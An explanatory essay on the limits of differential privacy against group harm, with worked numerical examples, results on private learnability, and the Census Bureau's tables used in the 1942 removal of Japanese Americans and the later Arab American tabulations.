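# Why individual-level privacy guarantees cannot prevent AI capabilities that harm groups

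## What individual privacy guarantees promise

Governments, companies and researchers use records on millions of people to publish statistics and train AI models. An individual-level privacy guarantee limits how much a statistic or a model can reveal about any one person whose record went into it. The best-known is differential privacy (DP), a mathematical definition introduced in 2006. The primer *Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018) lists Google, Apple, Uber and the US Census Bureau as users of DP.

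*Group harm* is harm that reaches people because of a group they belong to or a population they live in, whether or not anyone used their own record. For example, if a lender finds that borrowers from one district tend to repay late, it can turn away everyone who lives there, including people who never appeared in its data. Erasing any one borrower's record would not change the pattern or the refusals. How much can a guarantee about single records protect against group harm? Where it gives no protection, which other controls on data, models and their uses could help?

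### Disclosure control

Statistical agencies had to publish statistics from confidential records decades before computer scientists took up the problem. The methods they use to do this without revealing individual respondents are called *disclosure control*, and *Statistical Data Privacy* (Slavković and Seeman, 2022) dates them to the 1960s. *Glossary on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Elliot, Hundepool and colleagues, 2009) describes the main techniques. An agency can suppress a table cell that counts too few people, but it must then suppress some harmless cells too, because a reader could otherwise recover the missing number by subtracting the visible ones from the total. It can swap values between similar records from different areas, so that nobody can be sure an unusual household lives where the table places it. It can also round the counts or add random noise to them.

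These methods work best against the attacks that their designers thought of, and some attacks are easy to miss. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) gives the example of asking how many people in a dataset have trait X, and then how many have trait X and are not 84-year-old jazz saxophonists. Both answers are totals over many people, but if the dataset contains only one such saxophonist, the difference between them reveals whether that person has the trait. Removing names does not help much either. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in a dataset without names by matching sex, postcode and date of birth against the public voter roll. Those three facts single out 87 percent of Americans, according to *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft that the US standards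 agency NIST replaced with a final version in 2025.

Slavković and Seeman add that an agency often cannot publish the details of its method without revealing more of the data, and that the combined risk of two releases is hard to work out even when the risk of each is clear. Agencies still rely on the older methods. *Differential privacy in statistical agencies* (2025), a set of slides by a researcher, states that almost all the methods agencies now use fall outside DP.

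Statistical agencies have long accepted one kind of leak, which Elliot and colleagues call inferential disclosure. If a table shows that income rises closely with house price, anyone who looks up the price of a neighbour's house can estimate the neighbour's income. Elliot and colleagues give two reasons why agencies generally do not worry about this. Showing how variables relate is a main purpose of statistics, so an agency that treated every inference as a disclosure could publish nothing. Such inferences also describe aggregates, which often makes them poor predictors of individuals. The first reason still holds, but the second depends on how well people can predict, and prediction has improved a great deal since 2009.

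### An aim that no useful release can meet

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius had proposed a stricter standard, under which a disclosure takes place whenever a release lets someone determine a confidential value more accurately than they could without it. By that standard, a release is safe only if no reader learns anything about any individual from it.

Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful release can meet the standard in general. In their example, somebody knows that the American broadcaster Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman but does not know the average. Someone then publishes a database of average heights by nationality. If the Lithuanian average is listed as 66 inches, the first person can work out that Gross is 64 inches tall. Adding a little noise to the published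 average would make this estimate only slightly less accurate. The inference works even if Gross is not in the database, so leaving her record out would not protect her.

The general proof sets the same trap for any release:

- Take the facts that readers learn from the release and could not have guessed, and distil from them a string of random-looking bits, *r*.
- Take some secret in the data, *y*, also written in bits.
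- Give the adversary a hint, which consists of *y* with each bit flipped wherever *r* has a 1, together with the recipe for distilling *r*.

The hint on its own is almost indistinguishable from random bits, but anyone who also has the release can work out *r*, undo the flips and read the secret. A second version of the proof uses error-correcting codes to cover noisy releases that are only roughly right.

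Dwork and Naor grant that an adversary with such a convenient hint is "arguably contrived", but their conclusion does not depend on that kind of hint being common, because "the obstacle is usefulness itself". A release containing no information would pass Dalenius's test. Everyday inferences have the same form but use a more likely hint, as when a study links smoking to lung cancer and the reader knows that a certain person smokes.

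### The added risk of taking part

Dalenius compared a world with the release to a world without it, whereas differential privacy compares a release that includes one person's record to a release that leaves it out. Gross's height is revealed in both cases, so it is not a breach under differential privacy.

Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be a randomised procedure that turns a dataset into an output, such as a table or a trained model. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

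Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ exchanged. The probabilities come only from the random choices inside M. The definition assumes nothing about an adversary's prior knowledge or computing power, which is its great advantage over disclosure control.

The number ε is the *privacy loss*. When δ is zero, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. In *Differential Privacy for Statistics*, Dwork and Smith (2009) imagine an insurer who consults the database before deciding whether to cover someone. If the insurer would refuse her with probability 2 percent without her record, including it can raise that probability to at most about 2.2 percent when ε = 0.1 and about 5.4 percent when ε = 1. When ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the upper bound exceeds 100 percent and rules nothing out. Vadhan states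 a similar guarantee in terms of belief. The probability an adversary assigns to any fact about her after seeing the output is within 2ε of what it would have been if her record had been left out.

Dwork and Smith had in mind values of ε such as 0.01 or 0.1, and in some cases ln 3 (about 1.1). Near and Darais report that many deployments use looser values, between 1 and 20, and that the larger of these did not always give meaningful privacy in experiments. Losses also add up when the same data is analyzed repeatedly, so ten analyses at ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of at most 1.

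Vadhan interprets the term δ as an upper bound on the probability that the protection breaks down altogether. It has to be tiny, because a procedure that picks one of *n* people at random and publishes that person's full record satisfies the definition as soon as δ exceeds 1/*n*. For a dataset of a million people, even a δ of two in a million would permit this procedure, which is certain to expose one person.

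The strength of a privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one record, the *unit of privacy*. Near and Darais imagine a coffee stand that sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to the same customer. If the unit is a single purchase, the guarantee obscures whether she bought 610 or 611. It may well fail to hide whether she bought a handful or several hundred, because those datasets differ in hundreds of records and a guarantee of ε for one record weakens to kε for k records. If the unit is a person, the guarantee covers all her purchases, yet it could have the same ε as the per-purchase guarantee. For a language model, the unit may be a document or only a stretch of text, and one person may appear in thousands of them.

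### Noise in a count and in a neural network

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to add noise to a count. Suppose 300 people in a town have diabetes. One person's record can change the count by at most 1. The *Laplace mechanism* publishes the true count plus a random number *z*, whose probability density is proportional to e^(−ε|z|). Shifting *z* by 1 changes that density by a factor of at most e^ε. If one patient's record were removed, the true count would be 299. Any published figure, such as 310, is at most e^ε times as likely under one count as under the other, which satisfies the definition with δ = 0.

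With ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14 and stays within 30 of zero 95 percent of the time. This is enough to hide one patient, and it gives a count of 300 cases a typical error of about 5 percent. A country with 3 million cases would get the same noise, but the error would be about one part in 200,000. The amount of noise depends on how much one person can change the result, not on the size of the dataset, so the mechanism reports facts about larger populations more precisely. Dwork and Smith describe a similar result for more elaborate statistics. For a broad class of models, the noise that DP needs becomes negligible compared with ordinary sampling error as the data grow.

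Machine learning needs a longer recipe. A neural network learns through a long series of small corrections. At each step the training program takes a batch of examples, works out for each one how the network's internal weights should change to fit it better (the gradient), and moves the weights by the average. *DP-SGD*, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, alters the routine as follows:

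1. Draw a batch at random and compute each example's gradient separately.
2. Shrink any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, so that no example can pull harder than the limit allows.
3. Add up the gradients, add random noise in proportion to the limit, and only then update the weights.
4. Keep account of the privacy loss over all the steps, which gives the final ε and δ for the finished model.

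The noise hides the effect of one unusual example, but not the combined effect of a hundred thousand examples that pull the same way over the course of training. A model can therefore still acquire a *capability*, such as predicting a trait or answering questions about pathogens, if enough examples teach it. Vadhan proves that no further processing of a differentially private output can weaken the guarantee, so it also holds whatever anyone later does with the model. But it protects only the training records and does not limit what the model's users work out about other people.

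### Two forms of group harm

*Group inference* means learning a pattern that holds for a group and applying it to the group or to anyone who seems to belong to it. DP allows this by design. Near and Darais tell practitioners that it "does not prevent somebody from making inferences about you".

One form of group harm occurs when somebody uses such a pattern to identify members of a group and treat them worse, as the lender does with the district. *Enforcing Demographic Coherence* (2025) argues that privacy harms will increasingly come through predictive algorithms. On this account, an algorithm may cause harm just by raising confidence that a person or group has some attribute, even without establishing it for certain. An average over a population can also hide what happens to a vulnerable subgroup.

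In advertising, an inference about a group can come close to an ordinary breach of privacy. An advertiser chooses an audience of particular people, who differ from the general population by design, and requests statistics about them under differential privacy. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) considers a link between science-fiction books and cancer in such an audience. The link reflects the health of those specific people rather than a general truth about books. They never see the result, but the advertiser does and can apply it to each of them.

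Specialists disagree about whether to call this a privacy violation. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* argues that learning statistical patterns is exactly what DP should permit. Eleven of the 13 panellists in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) took a similar view, agreeing that attribute disclosure concerns only people in the dataset and that penalising accurate predictions about anyone else "requires a broader ethical framework"; one disagreed and one was uncertain. This narrower definition is defensible and keeps statistics possible, but it does not help the person whom the lender turns away. If that harm falls outside privacy, protection against it has to come from something other than a privacy guarantee.

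The other form of group harm comes from general knowledge rather than from sorting people. A model trained on thousands of biology papers may learn things that would help a user make a pathogen more dangerous. That pathogen could harm people who neither appear in the training data nor resemble anyone who does. The papers may all be public and contain no secrets about anyone. Removing any one paper would leave the model almost as knowledgeable as before, so with enough papers a training run could satisfy differential privacy at a small ε and still produce the dangerous capability.

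## A smoking study under differential privacy

Writers on differential privacy usually explain its limits with a study of smoking and cancer. In *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, Dwork (2011) tells the story of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums go up after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. This happens whether or not her data was in the study. The finding also helps her, because it leads her to join a programme to quit smoking. Dwork gives no numbers, so all figures for the study below are invented to illustrate the size of each effect.

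Suppose researchers follow 20,000 smokers and 80,000 non-smokers, and cancer develops in 3,000 of the smokers (15 percent) and 800 of the non-smokers (1 percent). The group sizes are public, and the researchers protect only the diagnoses. They publish both cancer counts with Laplace noise at ε = 0.5. One person's diagnosis can change only one of the counts, and only by 1, so the whole release satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.5.

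### What the insurer learns

The noise on each count has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 2.8 cases. Among 20,000 smokers, that is about 0.014 percentage points on the 15 percent rate. The study also has sampling error, which is unrelated to privacy, because another 20,000 smokers from the same population would have had a slightly different number of cancers. This error is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 20,000), or about 0.25 percentage points, 18 times the noise. Together the two errors come to 0.2529 points, compared with 0.2525 for the sampling error alone.

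Suppose an insurer pays $50,000 for each case of cancer. Before the study it knew only the overall rate of 3.8 percent, so it charged everyone $1,900 for this risk. After the study it can charge smokers $7,500 and non-smokers $500. The noise typically moves the smokers' price by about $7. If Mary took part, her own diagnosis moves it by $2.50. The study's finding raises it by $5,600, and the insurer can charge the new price to every smoker, including those who were never in the study.

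In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) hold that nobody has leaked the smoker's information in such a case: "It is the conclusions reached in the study that affect the smoker". Not everyone accepts that this settles the question of privacy, but the smoker pays the same premium either way. Vadhan points out that differential privacy prevents an analyst from picking particular people, such as promising customers, out of a dataset. The insurer doesn't need to do that, because it can ask each applicant whether they smoke and look up the rate.

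*Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Ghosh and Kleinberg, 2017) shows that how much such a release can change a reader's beliefs about one person depends on what the reader already knows. If the reader considers people's diagnoses independent, the release can multiply the probability of any fact about Mary by at most e^ε, which is 1.65 here. A reader who is unsure how common cancer is among smokers can learn much more, because every other smoker's diagnosis is then evidence about hers. The insurer's estimate of Mary's risk rises from 3.8 to 15 percent, a factor of almost 4. Infection and heredity also make people's data dependent. For yes-or-no data with positive dependence of this kind, Ghosh and Kleinberg found that no differentially private mechanism allows stronger inferences than adding Laplace noise to a sum, which is the mechanism used in this study.

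### The group-size bound

A guarantee for one record also gives some protection to several records together. Suppose that k diagnoses change. Start from the original dataset D₀ and change one record at a time, which gives D₁, D₂ and so on up to D_k. Each step can change the probability of any set S of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε, so

Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D_k) ∈ S].

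This proves the *group-size bound* used in the coffee-stand example, under which ε for one record becomes kε for k records. The technical literature calls this bound "group privacy", although it concerns a set of k records, not what anyone infers about a population.

If the guarantee includes a δ, each step adds another δ and multiplies the earlier ones by e^ε. Vadhan shows that the total for a group of k people is at most k · e^(kε) · δ. With ε = 0.5 and a δ of one in a million, this exceeds 1 for any group of 28 or more people, so the bound guarantees them nothing.

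For a noisy count with δ = 0, the bound is exact. If k people with cancer had been healthy, the true count would be lower by k, and some published values would be exactly e^(kε) times as likely. At ε = 0.5 this factor is 1.65 for one person and 148 for ten.

To hide the finding itself, the researchers would have to choose a smaller ε. If smokers had the same 1 percent rate as non-smokers, 200 of them would have cancer instead of 3,000, so the finding consists of the other 2,800 cases. Protecting those cases at a combined ε of 1 would require an ε of 1/2,800 for each record. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 4,000, and about one time in six the study would report a negative number of cancers. Any figure it published would be at most 2.7 times as likely with 3,000 cases as with 200, so readers would learn very little about whether smoking is dangerous.

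The table shows the noise that the researchers would need to hide groups of different sizes, always at a combined ε of 1.

| People hidden together | ε for each record | Noise on the smokers' count (standard deviation) | Effect on the 15 percent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.007 points |
| 28 | 0.036 | 40 | 0.2 points |
| 280 | 0.0036 | 400 | 2 points |
| 2,800 | 0.00036 | 4,000 | 20 points |

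In a study of this size, hiding a family or a workplace reduces accuracy only slightly. Even with enough noise to hide 280 people, smokers clearly have more cancer than non-smokers. The finding disappears only when the noise is large enough to hide the cancer cases it is based on.

A larger study would not make the excess easier to hide. With 2 million smokers, the excess would be 280,000 cases, and hiding it would take 100 times as much noise. Some privacy definitions hide chosen facts about a group, but any definition that hid the excess would stop the study from reporting it.

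### What can be learned privately

Machine learning is used to find more complicated patterns than a difference between two rates. In *What Can We Learn Privately?*, Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008) asked which of these patterns an algorithm can find under differential privacy. They used a standard mathematical model of learning called *PAC learning* (short for "probably approximately correct"). In this model, an algorithm receives random labelled examples from a population and must find a rule that will probably label new examples from the same population with few errors. In one of their illustrations, each example is a person's gender, age and blood pressure history, and the label records whether that person has had a heart attack.

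Their general method works for any finite list of candidate rules:

1. Count the training examples that each rule gets wrong.
2. Choose one rule at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε × mistakes / 2).

One person's record can change each rule's number of mistakes by at most 1, so the random choice satisfies differential privacy. The method still strongly favours accurate rules. At ε = 0.5, a rule that makes 100 more mistakes than another is about 72 billion times less likely to be chosen. The result therefore depends on patterns that appear in hundreds of records and hardly at all on any single record.

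A long list contains many bad rules, and there must be enough data to outweigh all of them together, but the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. By the formula in the proof, about 40,000 examples are enough to come within 5 percentage points of the best of a million rules with 95 percent confidence at ε = 0.5, and about 73,000 are enough for a trillion rules. In both cases, sampling error determines the number and privacy adds nothing to it. In less favourable cases, this method needs up to about 1/ε times as many examples as its non-private counterpart. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues conclude that "almost anything learnable is learnable privately", if computing time does not matter.

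Many algorithms can learn without access to individual examples, using only approximate averages such as the share of people over 60 who have had a heart attack. This is called *statistical-query learning*. The smoking study uses two such averages. A data holder can add noise to each average, so algorithms that learn this way can learn the same things under differential privacy.

Kasiviswanathan and colleagues proved that statistical queries can learn exactly what can be learned under a stricter form of privacy, in which people randomise their own records before handing them over, so nobody else holds the true data. In one old survey technique, each person gives the true answer with probability 2/3 and the false one with probability 1/3, for an ε of about 0.7. If everyone in the smoking study reported their diagnosis this way, the researchers could correct for the expected number of false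 answers. They would estimate the smokers' rate as 15 percent, with a standard error of about 1 point, and the non-smokers' rate as 1 percent, with a standard error of about 0.5 points. The insurer would still learn that smokers have far more cancer.

### Rules that no private algorithm can learn

Some lists of rules are infinite, and the formula above does not apply to them. One example is the list of all rules of the form "everyone with blood pressure above c is at risk", where c can be any number. Without privacy, such a cutoff is easy to learn from a few examples. Alon, Livni and colleagues (2018) proved in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* that no differentially private algorithm can learn it when c has infinitely many possible values. They compared datasets that differ in a single record. An accurate learner's outputs depend on where that record lies, and when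 there are too many possible positions, they depend on it more than privacy allows.

This obstacle rarely matters in practice, because real measurements have limited precision. If blood pressure can take N values, the theorem requires the number of examples to grow only as fast as log\* N, the number of times one must take a logarithm to bring N down to 1. For a number N with almost 20,000 digits, log\* N is 5.

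The general dividing line comes from a guessing game unrelated to privacy. An opponent presents examples one at a time, and the learner guesses each label before being told the right answer. All the right answers must fit a single rule on the list. The *Littlestone dimension* of the list is the number of mistakes the opponent can force on even the best learner. It is infinite for cutoffs with unlimited precision, because the opponent can always place the next example in the gap where the cutoff might still lie.

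Alon and colleagues showed that an algorithm can privately learn a list of yes-or-no rules only if the list's Littlestone dimension is finite. Bun, Livni and Moran (2020) proved in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* that the converse also holds, so an algorithm can privately learn every list whose Littlestone dimension is finite. Together, these results settle in principle which lists an algorithm can learn under differential privacy with a small δ.

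Some models describe a whole population instead of answering a yes-or-no question. For these models, Afzali, Ashtiani and colleagues (2026) proved in *Actually, All Learnable Distribution Classes Are Privately Learnable* that if an ordinary algorithm can learn a type of probability distribution to any desired accuracy, a differentially private algorithm can too.

### Why the patterns apply to strangers

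The method of Afzali and colleagues shows how an algorithm can reveal a fact about a population while protecting each individual's privacy. They split the data into separate parts and train an ordinary learner on each. Each learner then generates an artificial dataset using the same random numbers, so learners whose training gave similar results usually generate identical datasets. The algorithm releases an artificial dataset only if enough of the learners generate it. Each person's record is in one part and can change only one learner's dataset, but a fact about the population appears in nearly all the parts.

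*A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett et al., 2019) credits Frank McSherry with a more general argument that applies to any private algorithm. Suppose the algorithm selects a pattern from a dataset. If a stranger from the same population replaced one participant, the algorithm would still have to select each pattern with nearly the same probability, so the pattern it selects is almost as likely to hold for the stranger as for the participant. On average, the share of people who fit the pattern therefore differs between the dataset and the population by at most about ε. At ε = 0.1, that is about 10 percentage points. At ε = 1 the bound is useless, although the real difference may be much smaller, as it is in the smoking study.

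Analysts who keep testing new ideas on the same data tend to find patterns that exist only by chance. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) showed that differential privacy protects against this even when each question depends on the earlier answers. According to Jung and colleagues, the amount of data needed for a given accuracy then grows with the square root of the number of questions. It would grow in proportion to the number of questions if the analyst used fresh data for each one.

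These results are good for science, but an insurer can apply the same population-wide patterns to people it knows little about.

### The cost in data and computing

None of these theorems guarantees that private learning is possible with few examples. When Bun and colleagues proved that every list with a finite Littlestone dimension d has a private learner, the number of examples their method needed was doubly exponential in d. For d = 10, ignoring constants, that number has about 300 digits. They described the equivalence as mostly of theoretical interest. Later methods reduced the requirement to roughly d⁶ and then d⁵. Moran and Yan (2026), in *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes*, reduced it to d log d, which is a few dozen for d = 10, again ignoring constants.

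Privacy can still substantially increase the amount of data needed for learning. *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (Dharangutte and Sanyal, 2026) studies rules that set a lower and an upper limit on each of several measurements. It proves that the number of examples privacy requires adds up over the measurements, so learning a rule with 100 of them takes at least about 100 times log\* N examples. The previous lower bound was about 100 plus log\* N. For distributions, the method of Afzali and colleagues trains its ordinary learners to much higher accuracy than the final result has. If an ordinary learner needs 1,000 examples to reach a third of the permitted error, the method's learners must reach an error of about one in 512,000.

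Computing time can also limit private learning. The general method of Kasiviswanathan and colleagues has to score every rule on the list, which is infeasible for very long lists. *Order-Revealing Encryption and the Hardness of Private Learning* (Bun and Zhandry, 2015) constructs a learning problem that an ordinary algorithm can solve efficiently but no efficient private algorithm can. The problem uses a form of encryption that lets anyone compare two encrypted numbers, so it does not resemble everyday data. The theorems also do not predict how much accuracy a neural network loses when trained with DP-SGD. A shortage of data or computing power may keep a private model from learning a harmful pattern, but this protection weakens as either becomes cheaper.

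### Groups too small to see

Differential privacy can hide a finding about a group if the group is small enough. Suppose eight of the 20,000 smokers carry a rare gene variant and four of these eight have cancer. At the general rate for smokers, only about one would. If the researchers publish a separate count for the carriers at ε = 0.5, the noise again has a standard deviation of 2.8, and the published figure could easily be anywhere from −2 to 10. Any such figure is at most 4.5 times as likely with four cases as with one, so an insurer would have little reason to charge carriers more because of it.

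For a rate of 15 percent and ε = 0.5, the noise is as large as the sampling error in a group of about 63 people and larger in smaller groups. This threshold rises to about 1,570 people at ε = 0.1 and falls below one person at ε = 5, which is within the range many real deployments use. More data also removes the protection. If 100 similar studies pooled their records, they would have 800 carriers and 400 cases, and noise at ε = 0.5 would change the 50 percent rate by only about 0.35 percentage points.

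Until then, the noise spares the carriers a special surcharge, but they still pay the higher price for smokers. If the variant made their tumours respond to a certain drug, the noise could also harm them by keeping doctors from noticing. The University of Washington's *Lecture 26 differential privacy* treats this as a fairness problem. Differential privacy hides the contribution of small groups by design, and the lecture says that using it without excluding minorities is very hard.

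## Census tables and the incarceration of Japanese Americans

A table of counts can show a government where members of a minority live without naming anyone. In 1942 the US Army used such tables, which the Census Bureau made from the 1940 census, to help remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. A government that wants to remove a group needs to know where its members live, whereas an insurer that wants to charge smokers more needs only a fact about smokers in general.

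Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941. In February 1942, President Roosevelt gave the War Department the power to exclude people from military zones, and in March General John DeWitt used it against Japanese Americans in California and parts of Washington, Oregon and Arizona. *Shutting Down Japantown* (Saavedra and Twinam, 2025) reports that the government held more than 120,000 people. The policy covered anyone with at least one-sixteenth Japanese ancestry, including children and US citizens. A baby born in 1941 appeared in none of the Census Bureau's tables but still had to leave home. Families could take only what they could carry, and many sold the rest for a fraction of its value. Saavedra and Twinam estimate that the removal left the Japanese American population of West Coast enclaves 25 to 50 percent smaller in 1950 than it would otherwise have been.

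The policy rested on two inferences about Japanese Americans as a group. The first was that their ancestry made them likely to be disloyal. At the time, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover thought nobody had made a security case for mass removal, and a federal commission later blamed the policy on race prejudice, war hysteria and failed political leadership. The second inference was about where Japanese Americans lived, and census data made it accurate.

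### What the Census Bureau supplied

The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer used government archives to work out the Census Bureau's role. Seltzer and Anderson (2001) report in *The Dark Side of Numbers* that the Bureau issued its first special release on people of Japanese ancestry two days after Pearl Harbor. The 1940 census had recorded race, so the Bureau only had to count answers it already held. Anderson says in LAist's *Yes, The Census Bureau Helped Make Japanese American Internment Possible* that the Bureau's director, J.C. Capt, began publicising these figures on his own initiative.

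In January 1942 the Census Bureau gave West Coast military authorities counts for each census tract, an area about the size of a neighbourhood. In late February it sent one of its most senior statisticians, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help with the removal. It also supplied maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. Kenneth Prewitt, who directed the Bureau from 1998 to 2001, told LAist that the Bureau could point the army to blocks where it was "much more likely to pick up an awful lot of the Japanese Americans".

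The army ordered people to report for removal, so it did not have to find every household itself. Tract and block counts could still help it judge how many people to expect and where to concentrate. It is hard to say how much longer the removal would have taken without these counts. Seltzer and Anderson argue more generally that perpetrators who cannot get the data may still carry out an abuse, but less efficiently, which can save lives or limit other harm.

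They call tables of this kind *mesodata*, meaning counts for areas small enough to guide an operation on the ground. Macrodata covers large areas such as states, and microdata consists of individual records. How small the areas must be depends on the place. A single total may be enough to find a minority in a small village, but in Los Angeles, which had 23,331 Japanese American residents, the army needed figures for tracts or blocks.

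Confidentiality law mainly protected microdata. The census law of 1929 prohibited any publication that would identify the data supplied by a particular person, and the tables did not do that. The Wall Street Journal's *How the Census Bureau Sent Japanese-Americans to Concentration Camps* (1989) reports that a Bureau spokesman used this argument that year to deny any breach of confidentiality. The same law said that nobody could use census information "to the detriment of the person or persons to whom such information relates". It is debatable whether a count of a neighbourhood "relates" to each person living there. Seltzer and Anderson judge that the Bureau broke the spirit of its promises, if not the letter, and in 2000 Prewitt apologised for the Bureau's role.

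### The Second War Powers Act and the list of names

Releasing the tables required no wartime change in the law. The Bureau released the first of them more than three months before Congress passed the Second War Powers Act in late March 1942. That act removed the protection for individual records.

In *Discussion*, Anderson and Seltzer trace the campaign for this change to 1939, when the Justice Department and military intelligence drafted a bill to open census records to investigators. William Austin, then the Bureau's director, opposed the bill, and its backers gave up. Austin had to retire in early 1941, and within days of replacing him, Capt began working for a similar change. His first bill stalled in the House of Representatives. After Pearl Harbor he asked for an executive order, did not get one, and then arranged an amendment to the war powers bill. In January 1942 he told an advisory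 committee that the law required him to keep individual information confidential, but that he would help the defence authorities check individuals if they wanted names. On March 21, six days before the bill became law, he told Dedrick to work "without being hampered by old Bureau habits, precedents, and practices".

For decades the Bureau denied that it had ever handed over names, but in 2007 Seltzer and Anderson presented memos showing that it had done so at least once. On August 4, 1943, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau requested the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington, D.C., area. The Secret Service, which was part of his department, was investigating threats to the president. The request followed reports that a man had talked of killing Roosevelt, but the man was already in a mental hospital. The Bureau supplied 79 names, according to the Los Angeles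 Times' *In 1943, Census released Japanese Americans’ data*.

In Scientific American's *Confirmed*, Seltzer suggests that the Bureau may have made other such disclosures, because it answered this request in only seven days. The records do not show that it gave out names of Japanese Americans elsewhere. The West Coast removal was largely complete by the summer of 1942, a year before the request, so this list cannot have guided the removal.

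The list was a disclosure about individuals, which is what differential privacy prevents. Anyone whose record was missing from the census file would also have been missing from the list, so no method of publishing a true list of names can satisfy differential privacy at a useful ε. But differential privacy limits what an agency releases, and the agency still holds the original records. Congress could suspend a legal duty to add noise, just as it suspended the duty of confidentiality until 1947.

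### The 1942 map with modern noise

Suppose the Bureau had protected its tract table with Laplace noise at ε = 0.5. Each person lives in only one tract, so the same ε would hold for the whole table. For a tract with 300 residents of Japanese ancestry, the army would see a figure between 294 and 306 about 95 percent of the time, and it would see a figure close to zero for a tract with none.

The table below shows the effect of the same noise on areas of different sizes. Only the Los Angeles figure is real.

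| Area | Japanese American residents | Published figure, 95 percent of the time | Error relative to the true count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 23,331 | 23,325 to 23,337 | 0.03 percent |
| One tract | 300 | 294 to 306 | 2 percent |
| A block in an enclave | 40 | 34 to 46 | 15 percent |
| A block with one family | 4 | −2 to 10 | 150 percent |

Noise begins to matter when the counts are very small. Imagine 1,000 blocks outside the enclaves, 20 of which have one Japanese American family of four each. With exact counts, the army could search only those 20 blocks. With noise at ε = 0.5, it might search every block with a published count of 4 or more. It would find about 10 of the 20 families and search about 66 blocks where no Japanese Americans lived. The privacy guarantee is weaker for a family than for one person, because ε = 0.5 for one person becomes 2 for a group of four, but the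 noise would still make the search much harder.

Publishing noisy counts for smaller areas hides isolated families but not the neighbourhoods where most of a concentrated group lives. If the 300 people in the tract were spread over 50 blocks, the army could add up the noisy block counts and usually get within about 40 of the true total. Swapping households between neighbouring blocks would not hide the enclave either, because it would hardly change the tract's total.

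Hiding all 300 people together, at a combined ε of 1, would require noise with a standard deviation of about 424, which is more than the count itself. A city-wide figure for Los Angeles with the same noise would typically be within 2 percent of the truth. Publishing only the city-wide figure, even without noise, would do more to hide the neighbourhoods because it does not show which parts of the city to go to.

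### The Arab American tables

In July 2004 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, obtained documents showing that the Census Bureau had again made special tables about a minority for a security agency. EPIC's *Freedom of Information Documents on the Census* describes two tables. The first, from August 2002, listed cities of at least 10,000 people with 1,000 or more residents of Arab ancestry. The second, from December 2003, ran to more than a thousand pages and gave counts by ZIP code for categories such as Egyptian, Iraqi, Lebanese and Palestinian. According to a joint statement by civil-liberties groups, published by the Arab American organisation ADC, the first table went to the Customs Service and the second to its successor in the Department of Homeland Security.

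A customs official said the agency wanted the figures to choose languages for airport signs about reporting currency. El-Badry and Swanson (2007), in *Providing census tabulations to government security agencies in the United States*, ask why the agency would then need figures by ZIP code or for cities without airports. Anderson and Seltzer call the explanation "patently absurd" and say the real purpose is unknown. This case therefore has no known harm to compare with the wartime removals.

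At ε = 0.5, noise would have changed little in the first table, since only cities within a few people of the 1,000 cutoff would have been likely to appear or disappear. In the second table, it would have obscured the smallest entries, such as three people of Moroccan ancestry in one ZIP code, but not the areas with large Arab American communities. These figures were already inexact because they came from a questionnaire that the Bureau sent to only a sample of households.

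The Bureau's director, Louis Kincannon, pointed out that the tables revealed nothing about individuals, were legal, and used data anyone could get from the Bureau's website. El-Badry and Swanson accept that the customs employee, with enough skill, could have made the tables on the website. Privacy International's *US census data on Arab-Americans given to Department of Homeland Security* quotes the deputy director's defence that the Bureau worried about how people used its information but had no authority to decide "which organization gets which information".

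### Reviewing who wants a table and why

The Bureau changed its procedure in August 2004. Until then, it had reviewed requests for special tables only when the customer paid for the work, and government agencies usually didn't pay. Under the new rule, according to American City & County's *Census Bureau Adopts Policy On Sensitive Data Release*, an associate director had to approve any law-enforcement or intelligence agency's request for a special table on a sensitive population. Sensitive populations included non-citizens, children, prisoners, people with limited English and small minority groups. If a table only rearranged published data, staff would direct the person requesting it to the website. If that was impractical, they would ask who the person worked for. Requests from security agencies or about sensitive populations then needed a senior official's approval.

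Such a review can stop the release of a table that passes every test of individual privacy. A noise mechanism works the same way whether a request comes from a health department or from an army planning a removal, but an official can notice when an agency's stated purpose does not match the data it wants. In April 2004 a Census analyst asked customs how it was using the ZIP code table, but only because superiors had raised questions, and four months after sending the file.

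Critics thought the rule, which stopped short of a ban, was too loose. In a letter that El-Badry and Swanson reprint, the National Asian Pacific American Legal Consortium asked for strict criteria and a presumption against sharing. El-Badry, who sat on a census advisory committee, complained that the Bureau already had guidelines for requests from law enforcement and had ignored them. In November 2004 the committee called for policies to stop the release of any racial or ethnic tables that could do harm. The Bureau appointed its first chief privacy officer in March 2005.

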